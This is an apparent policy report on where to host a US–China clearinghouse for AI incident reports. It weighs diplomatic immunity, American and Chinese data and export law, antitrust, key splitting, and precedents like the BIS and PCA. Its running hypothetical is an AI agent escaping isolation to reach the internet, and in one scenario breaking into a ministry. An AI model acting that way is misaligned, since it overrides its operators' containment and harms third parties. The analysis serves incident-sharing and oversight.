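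Keeping the servers and staff in different countries would appeal to a clearinghouse mainly because neither country would have both access to the servers and power over the staff. A government that wanted the American lab's report would have to break its promise in one country or put pressure on people in the other. But the arrangement would need two agreements instead of one, and the office would need protection as strong as the servers', because analysts in Singapore would still display the report on screens there.

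Estonia's treaty also depends on the data having a single owner. A clearinghouse would hold American and Chinese files, so its agreement would have to specify whose permission the host needed to enter. If either government could let the police in, it could expose the other's reports. Both governments should have to agree, and the two sets of files should probably have separate keys. A private foundation could rent the same kind of room but could not sign such a treaty, so it would have the physical security without the legal protection.

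### When a judge asks for the report

Suppose the American lab's report has been on the clearinghouse's server for three days when the escape becomes public. The lab's share price falls, an investor sues the lab, and the investor's lawyers ask a court in the host state for the original report.

If the clearinghouse is a private foundation, its lawyers can argue that the request is too broad or that the investor should ask the lab instead. The second argument is quite good, since the lab has its own copy. The judge might also limit who could read the report. But if the judge considers the report relevant and orders disclosure, the foundation has to comply. In Singapore, directors who refused could go to prison for contempt of court. A Swiss court could impose a fine and then use force to obtain the report.

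The foundation could not delete the file at this point, because destroying evidence after a court has asked for it can be a crime. If the staff had already deleted it under a fixed schedule, they would have nothing to hand over, though the judge could still call the analyst who had read it to testify.

A privileged body could skip the argument about relevance and send the court's order to the host's foreign ministry, citing its immunity. The ministry would inform the judge, who should then drop the request. If the lawyers tried the server company next, terms like those of the BIS would protect the file, but vaguer wording might leave room for a dispute. The lawyers could also ask the clearinghouse to waive its immunity, so the American lab should have a veto over waivers.

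Immunity would also prevent the Chinese lab from suing the clearinghouse in the host's courts if it lost a week's work because of a mistaken alert. Switzerland would require the clearinghouse to offer another way to settle the claim, such as arbitration. Singapore's Act has no such rule, so the founders would have to add one themselves. Without it, labs might hesitate to act on the clearinghouse's alerts because nobody could hold it responsible for its mistakes.

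A UN unit would have the strongest position against the judge. The UN's lawyers in New York would tell the host that the document was inviolable, and the host would have a treaty duty to make its courts respect that. If the judge persisted, the UN could go to the International Court of Justice. The American lab would have less control, however, because the UN would decide whether to waive immunity, and it sometimes gives documents to courts voluntarily without a waiver. The lab would need a written rule that the unit could not release a report without the lab's consent, and it would have to trust later secretaries-general to keep the rule.

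In all three cases the investor could still ask an American court for the lab's own copy, and immunity provided by Singapore, Switzerland or the UN would not cover that copy.

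## How far American and Chinese law follows the data

Immunity in Singapore or Switzerland can stop a local judge from taking a report from the clearinghouse. But every report goes, in edited form, from a lab in the United States or China to a lab in the other country. Both labs remain subject to their own country's law, as do any American or Chinese companies that supply the clearinghouse's computers.

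### Where American warrants reach

An American prosecutor who wanted the report of the escaped agent would probably get a subpoena or warrant for the American lab's own copy. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, matters when prosecutors can reach a lab's cloud provider but not the lab itself.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act after Microsoft refused to give prosecutors in a drug case data stored on a server in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains how the Act reversed that result. A provider of communications or cloud services under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad.

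The Act is therefore a bigger threat to Chinese reports than to American ones. If the clearinghouse rented servers in Zurich from Amazon, an American judge could order Amazon to produce a Chinese lab's original report and forbid it to tell the clearinghouse. Prosecutors would first have to show probable cause that the file contained evidence of a specific crime, a standard that the Justice Department calls perhaps the toughest in the world. American intelligence agencies have been able to get data more easily, because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let them collect foreigners' messages from American providers without a warrant for each person.

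The CLOUD Act would not help the investor who sued the American lab over the escape. American law generally bars cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' files to people in private lawsuits.

Renting from a European company instead of Amazon may not keep data out of American authorities' reach. According to Inside Privacy (2019), they can serve an order on a foreign company's US subsidiary for any data the subsidiary controls, including data that its parent holds. The Act doesn't define "control", as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out. The founders should therefore ask each supplier whether anyone in the United States could open the files.

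The clearinghouse could also seek immunity in the United States. A 1945 law lets the president give immunities, including inviolable archives, to international organizations in which the country takes part. The clearinghouse would then have a good legal argument against a warrant served on Amazon. But a president can also withdraw the immunities.

### What Washington would have to license

The American lab may need a licence before it sends anything. The Commerce Department's export rules cover technology as well as goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the legal definition of technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. A log showing that an agent changed one setting and reached the internet would probably need no licence for most recipients, but the lab might need one if the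 log also described the design of its advanced chips.

The export rules do not apply to unclassified technology that anyone can freely read. A clearinghouse would therefore avoid the question of licences if it posted its two-line alert on a public website, but might not if it sent the alert only to Chinese labs. Publishing the alert would be slower, because the staff would have to wait for a fix.

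Whether an American company needs a licence to share a report can depend more on who receives it than on what it contains. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that it considers a security risk. It added Huawei in 2019 and Zhipu, a Chinese developer of frontier models, in January 2025. American companies generally need a licence to send a listed company any unpublished technology that the export rules cover, however ordinary. Some of the Chinese labs that would learn most from a report might therefore be the hardest to send it to.

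The clearinghouse's own Chinese analysts raise a similar problem. If one of them opens a file containing controlled technology in Geneva, American rules generally treat this as sending the technology to China, so a licence to export the file to Switzerland would not be enough.

No published American rule now applies specifically to model weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 chip rule had a category for some weights, but the Commerce Department formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes little difference to a clearinghouse, which has no reason to handle weights.

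A bigger worry for the founders is that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026, and it covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown describes this use of the rules as unprecedented, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A similar letter about incident reports would force a lab to stop sending them that day, wherever the clearinghouse was.

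The department can also make exceptions. In 2020 it let American companies share some technology with Huawei in technical standards bodies, because the companies had been staying away from meetings for fear of breaking the rules. It extended the exception to other listed companies in 2022. The founders could ask for a similar exception for safety reports.

### Rivals and admissions

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, mainly to stop them from fixing prices or dividing up markets. A lab's account of how an agent escaped last month carries little risk of either. The risk grows if the account also reveals when the lab plans to release the model, and grows further if other labs then delay their own releases.

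Labs are nervous about antitrust law even when they share information only with other American companies. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about attempts to copy their models. They were unsure how much the law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

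There is also less official guidance than before. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would help American labs share information by protecting companies that do so in good faith about certain AI security risks. Companies would have to prove that they qualified and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Schnabel and Crane support the idea in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). In September, Gold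 reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had also tried to put an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. Congress does not appear to have passed either version.

The bill would be an awkward basis for sharing information with China, because Sen. Jim Banks presents it as a way for American companies to defend themselves against "Communist China" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might help more, since it lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but Roll Call reported in June 2026 that its long-term renewal had stalled. It is also unclear how well the act would cover a report about an AI model's behaviour, as opposed to the flaw the model used.

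Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration has criticized AI companies for seeking a much broader antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. A clearinghouse doesn't need the labs to agree on any slowdown, so its founders would do well to keep their request separate from the companies' request. They could also reduce the antitrust risk by leaving prices, customers and release dates off the incident form.

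A report can also hurt the lab that wrote it. If the American lab wrote that its engineers had ignored two warnings before the escape, the investor's lawyers could use that sentence against it in an American court. They could also compare the report with what the lab had told its shareholders about safety. Having a lawyer write the report wouldn't help much, because a company usually loses the protection for legal advice when it shows that advice to outsiders.

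Congress addressed a similar problem for hospitals in 2005 with a law that keeps most reports of medical errors out of court if hospitals prepare them for approved safety organizations. Patients who sue can still get the hospital's ordinary medical records. A law like this for AI would let the American lab write frankly and still let the investor get the original logs. Only Congress could pass it, whichever host the founders chose.

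### What a Chinese lab may send

If the escape happened at a Chinese lab and the report went the other way, the lab would need to consider at least four Chinese laws before sending anything.

The best known is China's Data Security Law of 2021. Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities" without official approval, in the translation on China Justice Observer. It also binds foreign companies operating in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) puts the maximum fine for a company at 5 million yuan, about $700,000. Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law doesn't name the authority that can give approval.

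Article 36 probably doesn't stop a Chinese lab from reporting to a clearinghouse, because a clearinghouse is neither a court nor a police force. That argument would be weaker if the founders chose a government regulator to run the clearinghouse. Article 36 also gives the lab a legal reason to refuse if the original stays in China and a Swiss judge asks for it. American judges sometimes order companies to produce documents despite such laws, so a Chinese lab with business in the United States could still have to choose which country to disobey.

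Some data also needs a security review by CAC, China's lead AI regulator, before it leaves the country. This applies to large transfers of personal data and to "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Under rules from 2024, a company can assume that its data is not "important" unless the authorities have told it otherwise or included the data in a published list. A short incident report might therefore need no review. If it did, CAC would have 45 working days after accepting the application, and longer in complicated cases, which is too slow for an urgent alert.

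The most direct obstacle is China's rules on software flaws, which took effect in September 2021. A company that finds a flaw in its own network product must tell the industry ministry within two days, according to Clifford Chance. The rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's supplier. The Chinese lab could tell the isolation program's maintainers about the flaw, but apparently not the clearinghouse until the flaw was public.

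Beijing takes the reporting requirements in these rules seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet relied on, and told its maintainers in the United States. A month later China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

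The rules also affect American reports. If the clearinghouse warned Chinese labs about the isolation program before a fix existed, any of them that sold a product containing the program could have to tell the ministry within two days. The American lab would also have to assume that a Chinese lab's warning about the American lab's own weak point could reach Chinese officials within the week.

#### Secrets and spying

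China's secrecy laws are harder to plan for because officials decide what they cover. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects scientific and technological secrets as well as military ones. Anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets to a foreign organization can go to prison, in serious cases for life. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years over the purchase of a database about China's oil industry. His supporters said that officials had classified the database only after the sale. A Chinese engineer who knew of that case would want written clearance before describing a frontier model to foreigners.

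The Counter-Espionage Law covers still more, because since July 2023 its definition of spying has included unlawfully providing "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. In May 2023, Chinese state television showed police in the offices of Capvision, a Shanghai company that put paying clients in touch with industry experts. The authorities accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information. A clearinghouse's work would look quite similar, since it would ask Chinese experts technical questions and pass edited answers to foreigners.

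Immunity would protect an analyst in Geneva from arrest there, but Chinese law could still apply to her. The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) provides for legal action over data handling abroad that harms China's national security. If she is a Chinese citizen, the National Intelligence Law also requires her to assist China's intelligence work, whatever she has promised the clearinghouse.

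### The report at each stage

| Where the report is | American report going to China | Chinese report going to the United States | What the host's immunity changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original at the sending lab | American courts can demand it | Chinese authorities can demand it; foreign courts need Beijing's approval | Nothing |
| On its way to the clearinghouse | Export licence if it contains controlled technology | CAC review for important data; secrecy clearance; ban on unpublished flaws | Nothing |
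| With an analyst | Further licence may apply if the analyst is Chinese | Analyst may face Chinese secrecy law | Protects the analyst only in the host state |
| On the clearinghouse's server | A Chinese cloud company must help Chinese authorities | An American cloud company must obey American warrants | Keeps out the host's own courts |
| Edited copy at the receiving lab | Chinese authorities can demand it; Entity List companies need a licence | American courts can demand it | Nothing |

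Requiring a permit for each report would also undermine one of a clearinghouse's main advantages over a direct government channel, which is that it could keep a lab's name from both governments. If the American lab had to apply for a permit, the Commerce Department would know about the escape before the clearinghouse did, and CAC would learn about Chinese escapes the same way. A standing permit for all reports on an agreed form would avoid this, because a lab could check its own report against the form and send it without applying each time.

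### What storage design adds

The simplest safeguard is to send less. Singer, the Carnegie researcher, suggests that in talks between the two governments, neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge from fields such as biology that could increase risks. The same limits would suit an incident form. A short form with fixed fields would need fewer permits and leave less for a court to read. But if the American lab wrote only "the agent changed a network setting", the Chinese lab might not be able to tell whether its own agents could do the same. Each follow-up question would take a day or more, and a detailed answer might need the licence that the short form avoided.

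Deleting originals early keeps the clearinghouse's copies from everyone, including courts in countries that don't recognize its immunity. The staff could delete an original once they had sent the edited report and answered the first questions, perhaps after 30 days. They could then settle a complaint about their editing only if the lab still had the original and agreed to show it. An American lab that expected a lawsuit would have to keep its copy anyway.

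If the clearinghouse avoided American and Chinese cloud providers, neither government could use those companies to get the other side's reports. The clearinghouse could run its own servers, which would be inexpensive for a few hundred short files. But it would need people to update and guard them at all hours, and a small office may do this worse than Amazon or Alibaba. It would also need to choose its email, video call and backup services just as carefully, since an American warrant could reach a report that an analyst sent through an American email service.

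#### Splitting the keys

The clearinghouse could also encrypt each original so that no single person or institution can open it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a standard way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key to a file is the number 42. Software draws a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by 7 at each step, then gives one point on the line to each of three holders. The first gets 49, the second 56 and the third 63. Any two holders can redraw the line and find where it starts. One holder learns nothing, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems apply the same idea with enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

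The three holders of the key shares might be the American lab, the clearinghouse and a university in a third country. A judge who seized the clearinghouse's servers and its share of the key would get only unreadable data. An American warrant served on a cloud company would also produce only unreadable data if the company never had a key. The holders need to be in different countries because a court with power over two of them could order both to cooperate.

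Encryption may also reduce the need for export licences. Since 2016, American rules have generally not treated sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is properly encrypted, nobody on the way can decrypt it, and the company doesn't deliberately store it in China or certain other countries. An encrypted file stored in Singapore might therefore need no licence, but giving a Chinese analyst the means to decrypt it might require one.

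People from rival countries already share keys in this way. Since 2010, seven people around the world have held the means to restore a backup of the main security key for the internet's address system, and any five of them can do so together. The first seven included an American engineer and a Chinese engineer. But the group would be needed only in a disaster that may never happen, whereas a clearinghouse would have to open files every week.

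That would take time. If one holder was asleep in San Francisco and another was on holiday, an analyst might wait a day to read the report. An urgent alert should therefore travel on a separate short form that one analyst can open. Holders can also lose their keys. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat an election because one of three officials had lost his part of the key and the system needed all three. Letting any two of three holders open a file avoids this problem, but it would also let the clearinghouse and the university open the American lab's report without the lab. If the lab wanted a veto, its key would have to be required for every opening, and nobody could open the file if the lab lost that key.

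Splitting keys protects files in storage, but once two key holders have opened the report, the analyst can photograph the screen or remember what was on it. Analysts could instead read the original on a machine at the lab. The clearinghouse would then have much less to protect, but a Chinese analyst might need an American visa and an export licence, and the work would take days instead of minutes.

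### What the choice of host changes

Most of these legal problems would be the same in Singapore, in Switzerland or at an international organization. The American lab would have to follow the same export and antitrust rules, and the investor could ask for the same copy. The Chinese lab would face the same ban on reporting unpublished flaws abroad and the same uncertainty about state secrets. Each side's edited reports would still go to labs that the other government could search.

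The main legal difference between the hosts is whose courts must respect the clearinghouse's archive. Singapore and Switzerland can each bind only their own courts. American and Chinese courts must respect the UN's archives because both countries have joined the UN's 1946 convention. If a UN office used Amazon's servers to store a report from China, an American warrant for the report would break the convention. A new treaty body could have the same protection if both countries wrote it into the treaty.

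Singapore and Switzerland also differ in smaller ways. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code forbids people to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, and this can include collecting evidence for a foreign court. A Swiss data centre that received an American order would therefore have a legal reason to refer the Americans to the Swiss government. Singapore doesn't appear to have such a general rule. But Switzerland has had a treaty with the United States on mutual help in criminal investigations since the 1970s, which gives American prosecutors an established, if slow, way to ask for files. Both points matter mainly if the clearinghouse begins as an ordinary foundation, because its immunity should otherwise block such a request.

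American export rules give Switzerland a slight advantage. The November 2026 chip rule added Singapore but not Switzerland, and it also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. This would rarely matter, because few incident reports would contain technical details of chips.

Two standing permits, neither of which a host could issue, would help the founders more than any of these differences. The Commerce Department would have to let American labs send the agreed form to the clearinghouse and on to Chinese labs, including those on the Entity List. Beijing would have to exempt the same form from its data reviews and its ban on sharing unpublished flaws, and confirm in writing that a lab that filled it in correctly was not giving away state secrets.

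## Matching hosts to tasks and combining them

Because the host has little effect on American or Chinese law, the choice depends mostly on the three tests. The table assumes each candidate gives the clearinghouse the best legal terms it can realistically offer.

| Test | Direct channel | Singapore | Switzerland | UN or OECD office | New treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing with both governments | Good: both agreed to it in 2026 | Fair: its help with American chip checks may worry Beijing | Fair: neither has an obvious reason to refuse, but sanctions could change that | Poor: Washington would probably veto the UN, and Beijing the OECD | Fair: few obvious opponents if both control the rules |
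| Host's power over the body | None: no third government takes part | Considerable: a new order could change its immunities | Moderate: a negotiated agreement, usually with arbitration | Moderate: other members have a say in budget and rules | Small: the treaty fixes the rules, but the office is on someone's territory |
| Protection of held data | Poor: each government keeps what it receives | Good: an order can cover data on rented servers | Good, though Crypto AG hurt its reputation | Strong in law at the UN, with a poor security record | As strong as the UN's if the treaty says so |

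### Averages and vetoes

The founders might be tempted to score the hosts from this table and choose the one with the best average. The scores below are illustrative, and 10 is the best.

| Illustrative score | UN office | OECD office | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's acceptance | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Beijing's acceptance | 9 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Freedom from the host's control | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
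| Protection of data | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average, equal weights | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Average, Washington counted twice | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With equal weights, the UN office scores highest, although Washington would almost certainly refuse it. The founders could count Washington's view twice to fix this, but then the OECD office would score highest, and Beijing would refuse it. Neither office can win if each host is judged by its lowest score.

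The lowest score is the better guide because a clearinghouse needs reports from both countries. If Washington forbade American labs to send reports, a high score from Beijing would not make up for their absence.

The rule is crude, however, because it depends only on a candidate's worst score, so a small misjudgement of Beijing's attitude could decide between Singapore and Switzerland. It makes most sense for the two governments' consent. Once the founders have removed any host that either government would veto, they can weigh the other two tests in the ordinary way, because they can make up for a mediocre score on data protection, for example by deleting originals sooner. They could also ask each government privately which hosts it would refuse, which is easier to answer than which host it likes best.

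### A different answer for each task

| Task | First choice | Next best | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts | Direct channel for dangerous incidents | Singapore, which is also the first choice for minor ones | Speed and authority |
| Anonymised incident reports | New treaty body | Switzerland, then Singapore | Consent of both governments, safe originals |
| Evaluation methods | Direct meetings of government experts | Singapore as a venue | Danger of misuse |
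| Sensitive test results | No host: leave them with the lab | New treaty body whose analysts visit the lab | Lasting harm from a leak |

If the escaped agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, the alert should go through the direct channel, because only Washington could say that it had not ordered the intrusion. A clearinghouse would better handle the harmless escape in the hypothetical case, which officials might never pass on. That alert contains little worth stealing once a fix is out, and the clearinghouse's file on the incident would be nearly as harmless if it held only a short form with no logs. Legal protection therefore matters less than starting soon. Singapore is slightly better on that count, because ReCAAP's staff already send warnings from there and Singapore's AI exchanges have attracted labs from both sides.

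For anonymised incident reports, the direct channel falls from first place to near the bottom because it can't hide a lab's name from the lab's own government. The reports are also far more sensitive before they are anonymised than the alerts are. A new treaty body ranks first because its founders can write both governments' conditions into its rules. Without such a treaty, Switzerland ranks slightly ahead of Singapore as a host, mainly because Beijing seems less likely to veto it.

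Labs don't need anonymity to share evaluation methods, because they lose little by admitting that they have a good test. But the tests can be misused, and a third-party archive would only create another copy to steal. Government experts could compare methods in person, as Bessent already expects, and decide case by case what to hand over.

The American lab should probably keep its unreleased model's hacking scores private. If Chinese officials needed reassurance, the lab might be able to prove that the model scored below an agreed limit without revealing the score. Shih and colleagues discuss proof-based verification alongside approaches based on oversight and infrastructure, but caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

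### The bank in Basel

The founders could also combine hosts, and two older institutions show what that involves. The first is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), where central banks hold deposits and their officials meet. The US Federal Reserve took its seats on the BIS board in 1994, and China's central bank joined the BIS in 1996.

The BIS has been based in Basel since 1930. It also has offices in Hong Kong and Mexico City and has more recently opened technology centres in cities including Singapore, London, Stockholm and Toronto. The first two centres, in Basel and Hong Kong, could use existing BIS sites, but the Singapore centre had to wait for new institutional arrangements, according to Retail Banker International's *BIS to establish three financial innovation hub centres*.

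Each host country has to grant the BIS legal protection separately. According to dates published by the BIS, Britain's agreement took effect on the day of the second signature, Canada's after almost three months and France's after sixteen months. These periods don't include the negotiations. One centre is split between Paris and Frankfurt, so it needed agreements with both France and Germany.

The agreement with China, signed in May 1998 for the Hong Kong office, is the most useful to a clearinghouse. It makes the bank's records and data inviolable "at any time and in any place", lets the bank encrypt its official messages, and bars restrictions on moving its data in or out (Hong Kong Department of Justice, *Host Country Agreement Between the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 2001). The office opened two months after the signing, according to BIS (1998).

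Beijing has already given a bank most of the promises a clearinghouse would want. But the agreement covers data the bank holds, and a Chinese lab would still need clearance to send a report. For ordinary staff, the immunity clause mentions only Hong Kong's courts, so a Chinese analyst employed on the same terms might have no protection from a court in Beijing.

The BIS's headquarters agreement with Switzerland dates only from 1987. Before that, the bank relied on its 1930 charter and on a 1936 protocol that governments signed because the charter's immunity clause expressed their intentions imperfectly. The French text of the agreement, published by the BIS, contains two clauses that a clearinghouse should try to avoid. Either side can end the agreement with two years' notice, and the Swiss government may take precautions for national security, although it must consult the bank about protecting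 the bank's interests. The government could easily decide that a file about a dangerous AI model was a security matter.

#### A working clearinghouse for bank data

The BIS's International Data Hub already does something close to a clearinghouse's job. Since 2013 it has collected confidential figures on what the world's largest banks own and owe. According to the BIS, only designated officials at the banks' home supervisors receive the hub's confidential reports. A few international institutions sometimes get special reports of pooled figures, but only if all those supervisors approve.

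The hub grew out of an improvised exchange during the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (Hsu, 2023), a speech by the then acting head of a US bank regulator. Supervisors from several countries were trying to find out how much their banks stood to lose if firms such as Lehman Brothers failed. Each knew only about its own banks, so they combined their figures in one report. They moved the report to the BIS five years later. By 2023 the hub had data on 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions. Hsu did not name the jurisdictions, so it is unclear whether China takes part.

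#### What strained the bank

The BIS's worst failure as a custodian came in March 1939. Just after Germany occupied Prague, the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank, under German pressure, ordered the BIS to transfer gold to Germany's central bank. The order was formally valid, and the BIS carried it out. At Bretton Woods in 1944, Allied governments called for the BIS to close, but it survived. A clearinghouse that released an original whenever the lab consented could make the same mistake, because a government can force a lab to consent.

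In March 2022 the BIS suspended Russia's central bank from all its services and meetings. Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the BIS followed international sanctions as applicable. Chinese officials could reasonably fear the same treatment from a clearinghouse in Switzerland, unless the clearinghouse's treaty allowed safety reports to continue under sanctions.

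The bank was also in an awkward position over mBridge, a system for making payments between countries with central banks' digital currencies. It began the project in 2021 with the monetary authorities of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and the BIS says they had a basic working version by mid-2024. That October the bank announced it was leaving. Bloomberg Law's *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (2024) noted that Vladimir Putin had described the technology as a way to get round sanctions, and that China had supplied the underlying technology. The bank's head, Agustín Carstens, denied that it was leaving for political reasons, according to Zawya's *BIS to leave cross-border payments platform Project mBridge*. The American and Chinese central banks both remained members of the bank, so a shared body can apparently drop a contested project without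 breaking up.

### The court in The Hague

The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) dates from 1899, and both the United States and China belong to it. Despite its name, it mostly provides staff, rooms and record-keeping for arbitrators, whom the parties usually choose for each case. Its seat is in The Hague, and the PCA's *International Offices* lists five offices elsewhere, in Mauritius, Singapore, Buenos Aires, Vienna and Hanoi.

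The PCA also has agreements with 19 countries, including China and Singapore, that let it hold hearings there without needing a permanent office. The host country provides rooms and gives participants legal protection, under conditions similar to those in The Hague, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Host Country Agreements*.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) built up its presence in Singapore slowly. A first agreement in 2007 was followed by another in 2017, which provided for one permanent legal officer, according to Pinsent Masons. The office opened in January 2018. The amended version of the Government of Singapore's *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (Permanent Court of Arbitration) Order 2007* (2007) shows that the current agreement dates from April 2022. The PCA gets its hearing rooms there free, according to *Singapore Office* (Permanent Court of Arbitration).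 The Buenos Aires office took almost as long, opening ten years after Argentina's agreement, and the Hanoi office took eight years and required an extra protocol.

The hardest test of the PCA's relations with China was the case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea in 2013. The PCA kept the records and ran the hearings, while a separate tribunal of five arbitrators decided the case. China refused to take part and rejected the 2016 ruling, which went largely against it. During a hearing in July 2015, somebody planted malicious code on the PCA's website, and security researchers suspected hackers in China.

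But in January 2015, while the case was under way, China had signed an agreement with the PCA for hearings in Hong Kong, and that agreement is still in force. It may have lasted because the PCA's staff had not decided anything in the case. A clearinghouse's editors would find it harder to stay out of disputes, since they choose what each side reads from the other. The founders could at least send complaints about editing to outside arbitrators.

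### Four combinations and what they cost

The estimates below are rough. They assume each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, and leave out the permits labs would need from their own governments.

| Combination | Agreements with governments | Time before it could hold originals | Staff cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small treaty body in Singapore or Geneva | Two: the treaty and a headquarters agreement | One to three years | $5 million for 20 people |
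| Meetings in one country, data in another | Three: the treaty and one with each host | Up to a year or so more | $5 million, plus travel and a second site |
| Twin offices with matching rules | Three: the treaty and one with each host | Up to a year or so more | $7.5 million for 30 people |
| Modest start, immunity later | None at first, then two | Weeks to open, probably years for originals | $1.25 million for five people at first |

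A large AI lab could easily afford any of these sums, but somebody has to pay them every year. The BIS covers its costs from its banking business, which Swiss Spectator calls an exception among international organizations, and a clearinghouse would have no similar business to fund it.

**A small treaty body** is the simplest permanent arrangement. American and Chinese institutions have stayed in one, the BIS, for decades. Its history also suggests what the treaty should say about sanctions, forced consent and the host's security powers. If the body were in Singapore, the government would have to join it or add it to the special list of privileged organizations. Neither would be necessary in Geneva, but the founders would have to negotiate the clause on the host's security powers.

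**Separating meetings from data** is easy if only the meetings move. A clearinghouse with its analysts and servers in Geneva could meet in Singapore under an agreement like the PCA's, and might get free rooms. Participants would still need the kind of protection for their laptops and papers that China's agreement with the BIS gives visiting central bankers. Putting the servers in a different country from the analysts is harder, because the clearinghouse would then need full immunity in both countries.

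**Twin offices**, one in Singapore and one in Geneva, would let the clearinghouse keep working if one host became hostile. Matching rules for the two offices are feasible, since the BIS agreement with Sweden has almost the same waiver clause as the one with China. The offices should divide the original reports between them, because if both held a copy of the American lab's report, it would be only as safe as the less protected copy. If both offices worked from nine to six local time, they would cover about 16 hours a day, but both would be closed for almost exactly the Californian working day.

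**A modest start** has the most support from the two precedents. The Data Hub began as an exchange between supervisors, and the PCA spent a decade in Singapore with only a hearing agreement before it sent a permanent officer. Gavi also began without immunity. But the supervisors who shared figures in 2008 were public authorities with legal powers to collect and protect them. A private foundation for AI labs would lack those powers, so it would have to limit itself to invented reports and harmless alerts while the negotiations lasted.

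That limit would become harder to keep if the foundation did its job well, because labs that trusted the staff would send them more than the form required. The founders could have the reporting portal reject attachments until immunity was in force. They could also arrange for the foundation to close if the two governments had not signed an agreement by a set date, perhaps three years after opening.
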